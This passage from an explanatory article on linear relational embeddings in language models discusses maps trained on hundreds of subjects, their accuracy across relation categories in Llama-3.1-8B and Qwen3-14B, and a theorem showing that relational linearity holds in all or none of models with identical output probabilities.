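### Maps trained on more subjects

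An LRE uses only eight subjects, but adding more would probably not help much, since most scores stop improving after about five. The wording of the prompt also makes little difference. When Hernandez and colleagues tried four versions of the question about capitals, faithfulness stayed between 84% and 87%. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* reports that maps in OLMo-7B worked about equally well whether or not the model knew the facts used to fit them. Choosing different examples is therefore unlikely to fix a map with very low faithfulness.

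The use of Jacobians may be a bigger limitation. An average of local slopes can be a poor approximation even if a good linear map exists, and training a map on hundreds of subjects avoids this problem. Ravfogel and colleagues did this in their tests on pretrained models, writing the matrix as a product of two smaller ones with rank 512 to limit the number of parameters. The training loss was

1 − cos(Ws + b, d),

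where d is the output-matrix row for the first token of the true answer. A prediction counted as correct if this row matched the map's output better than any other row in the vocabulary. The table gives the average accuracy on new subjects over all the relations in each category, at the best layer.

| Category | Subjects | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 866 | 65% | 66% |
| Companies | 1,312 | 51% | 59% |
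| Buildings | 1,662 | 46% | 59% |
| Films | 442 | 40% | 46% |
| Programming languages | 328 | 48% | 55% |

These scores are close to the average faithfulness of 59% that Hernandez and colleagues obtained in GPT-J with only eight subjects per relation. The results aren't directly comparable, because the models, facts and targets all differ.

Ravfogel and colleagues call their target strictly more demanding than an LRE's, because the map has to produce the direction of the answer's output row. But the target is easier in another way, because it is the same for every French speaker. The map can therefore ignore all other differences between them, and it doesn't have to reproduce the model's mistakes.

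Large differences between relations remained even with more data. On Wikipedia facts that Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce, the trained maps gave the right answer for 86% of new subjects on languages spoken, 57% on citizenship and 35% on place of birth. This order is consistent with large answer sets being harder. But the training data also has fewer examples of each birthplace than of each language, so the low score for birthplaces may partly reflect a lack of data.

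The relations they scored did not include fathers or mothers. Testing fathers looks feasible, because LLaMA-13B named the right father for about 675 people in the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues. Researchers could train a map on 500 of these people and test it on the rest at every layer. If that map also failed, its failure would be much better evidence against a linear encoding of fathers than the LRE's low score.

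### Whether another model could succeed

Two models can agree on the probability of every possible next token and still use different internal vectors. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) prove in *All or None* that, for one form of relational linearity and under certain conditions, a map still can't fail in one such model and succeed in the other.

They write the probability of the next token y after a text x as proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the model's final activation and g(y) is the output-matrix row for y. Let s be a text such as "Rome" and q a continuation such as "is the capital of". The relation is linear if there is a matrix A and an offset a such that, for every text s,

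f(s + q) = A f(s) + a,

where s + q means the two texts joined together. The equation only has to hold in the part of the space that matters for the relevant answers.

The proof is short if the two models have the same number of dimensions and one of them uses its whole space, meaning that its final activations span it and so do the differences between its output rows. Equal probabilities then imply that the final activations of the two models, f and f*, differ only by an invertible matrix M, so that f(x) = M f*(x) for every text. Substituting this into the definition gives

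f*(s + q) = M⁻¹AM f*(s) + M⁻¹a.

This is another matrix and another offset, so the relation is linear in both models or in neither.

The general theorem also covers models with different numbers of dimensions and models that don't use their whole space. For these models, the linear relation must involve only the parts of the activations that affect the probabilities. The other parts can take any form without changing the output, so an equivalent model may lack a linear pattern found there.

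The theorem requires models to share a vocabulary and assign exactly the same probabilities to every text. For such models, it rules out the possibility that a successful map's linearity is an accident of how one model arranges its vectors. It also implies that a genuine failure would occur in every equivalent model. But separately trained models are unlikely to meet these conditions, and the theorem doesn't establish which relations are linear.

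The theorem also does not apply directly to an LRE, because f(s) is a final activation and an LRE usually takes the subject's activation from a middle layer. Two models with identical outputs could process a name differently in their middle layers, so a good LRE for fathers could exist in only one of them.

The same relations tend to be difficult in different models. Hernandez and colleagues ranked relations by faithfulness in three models, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and 0.58 between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. The theorem doesn't explain this agreement, because the models have different outputs. The agreement could come from similar training text, or from using the same dataset and scoring method for all three.
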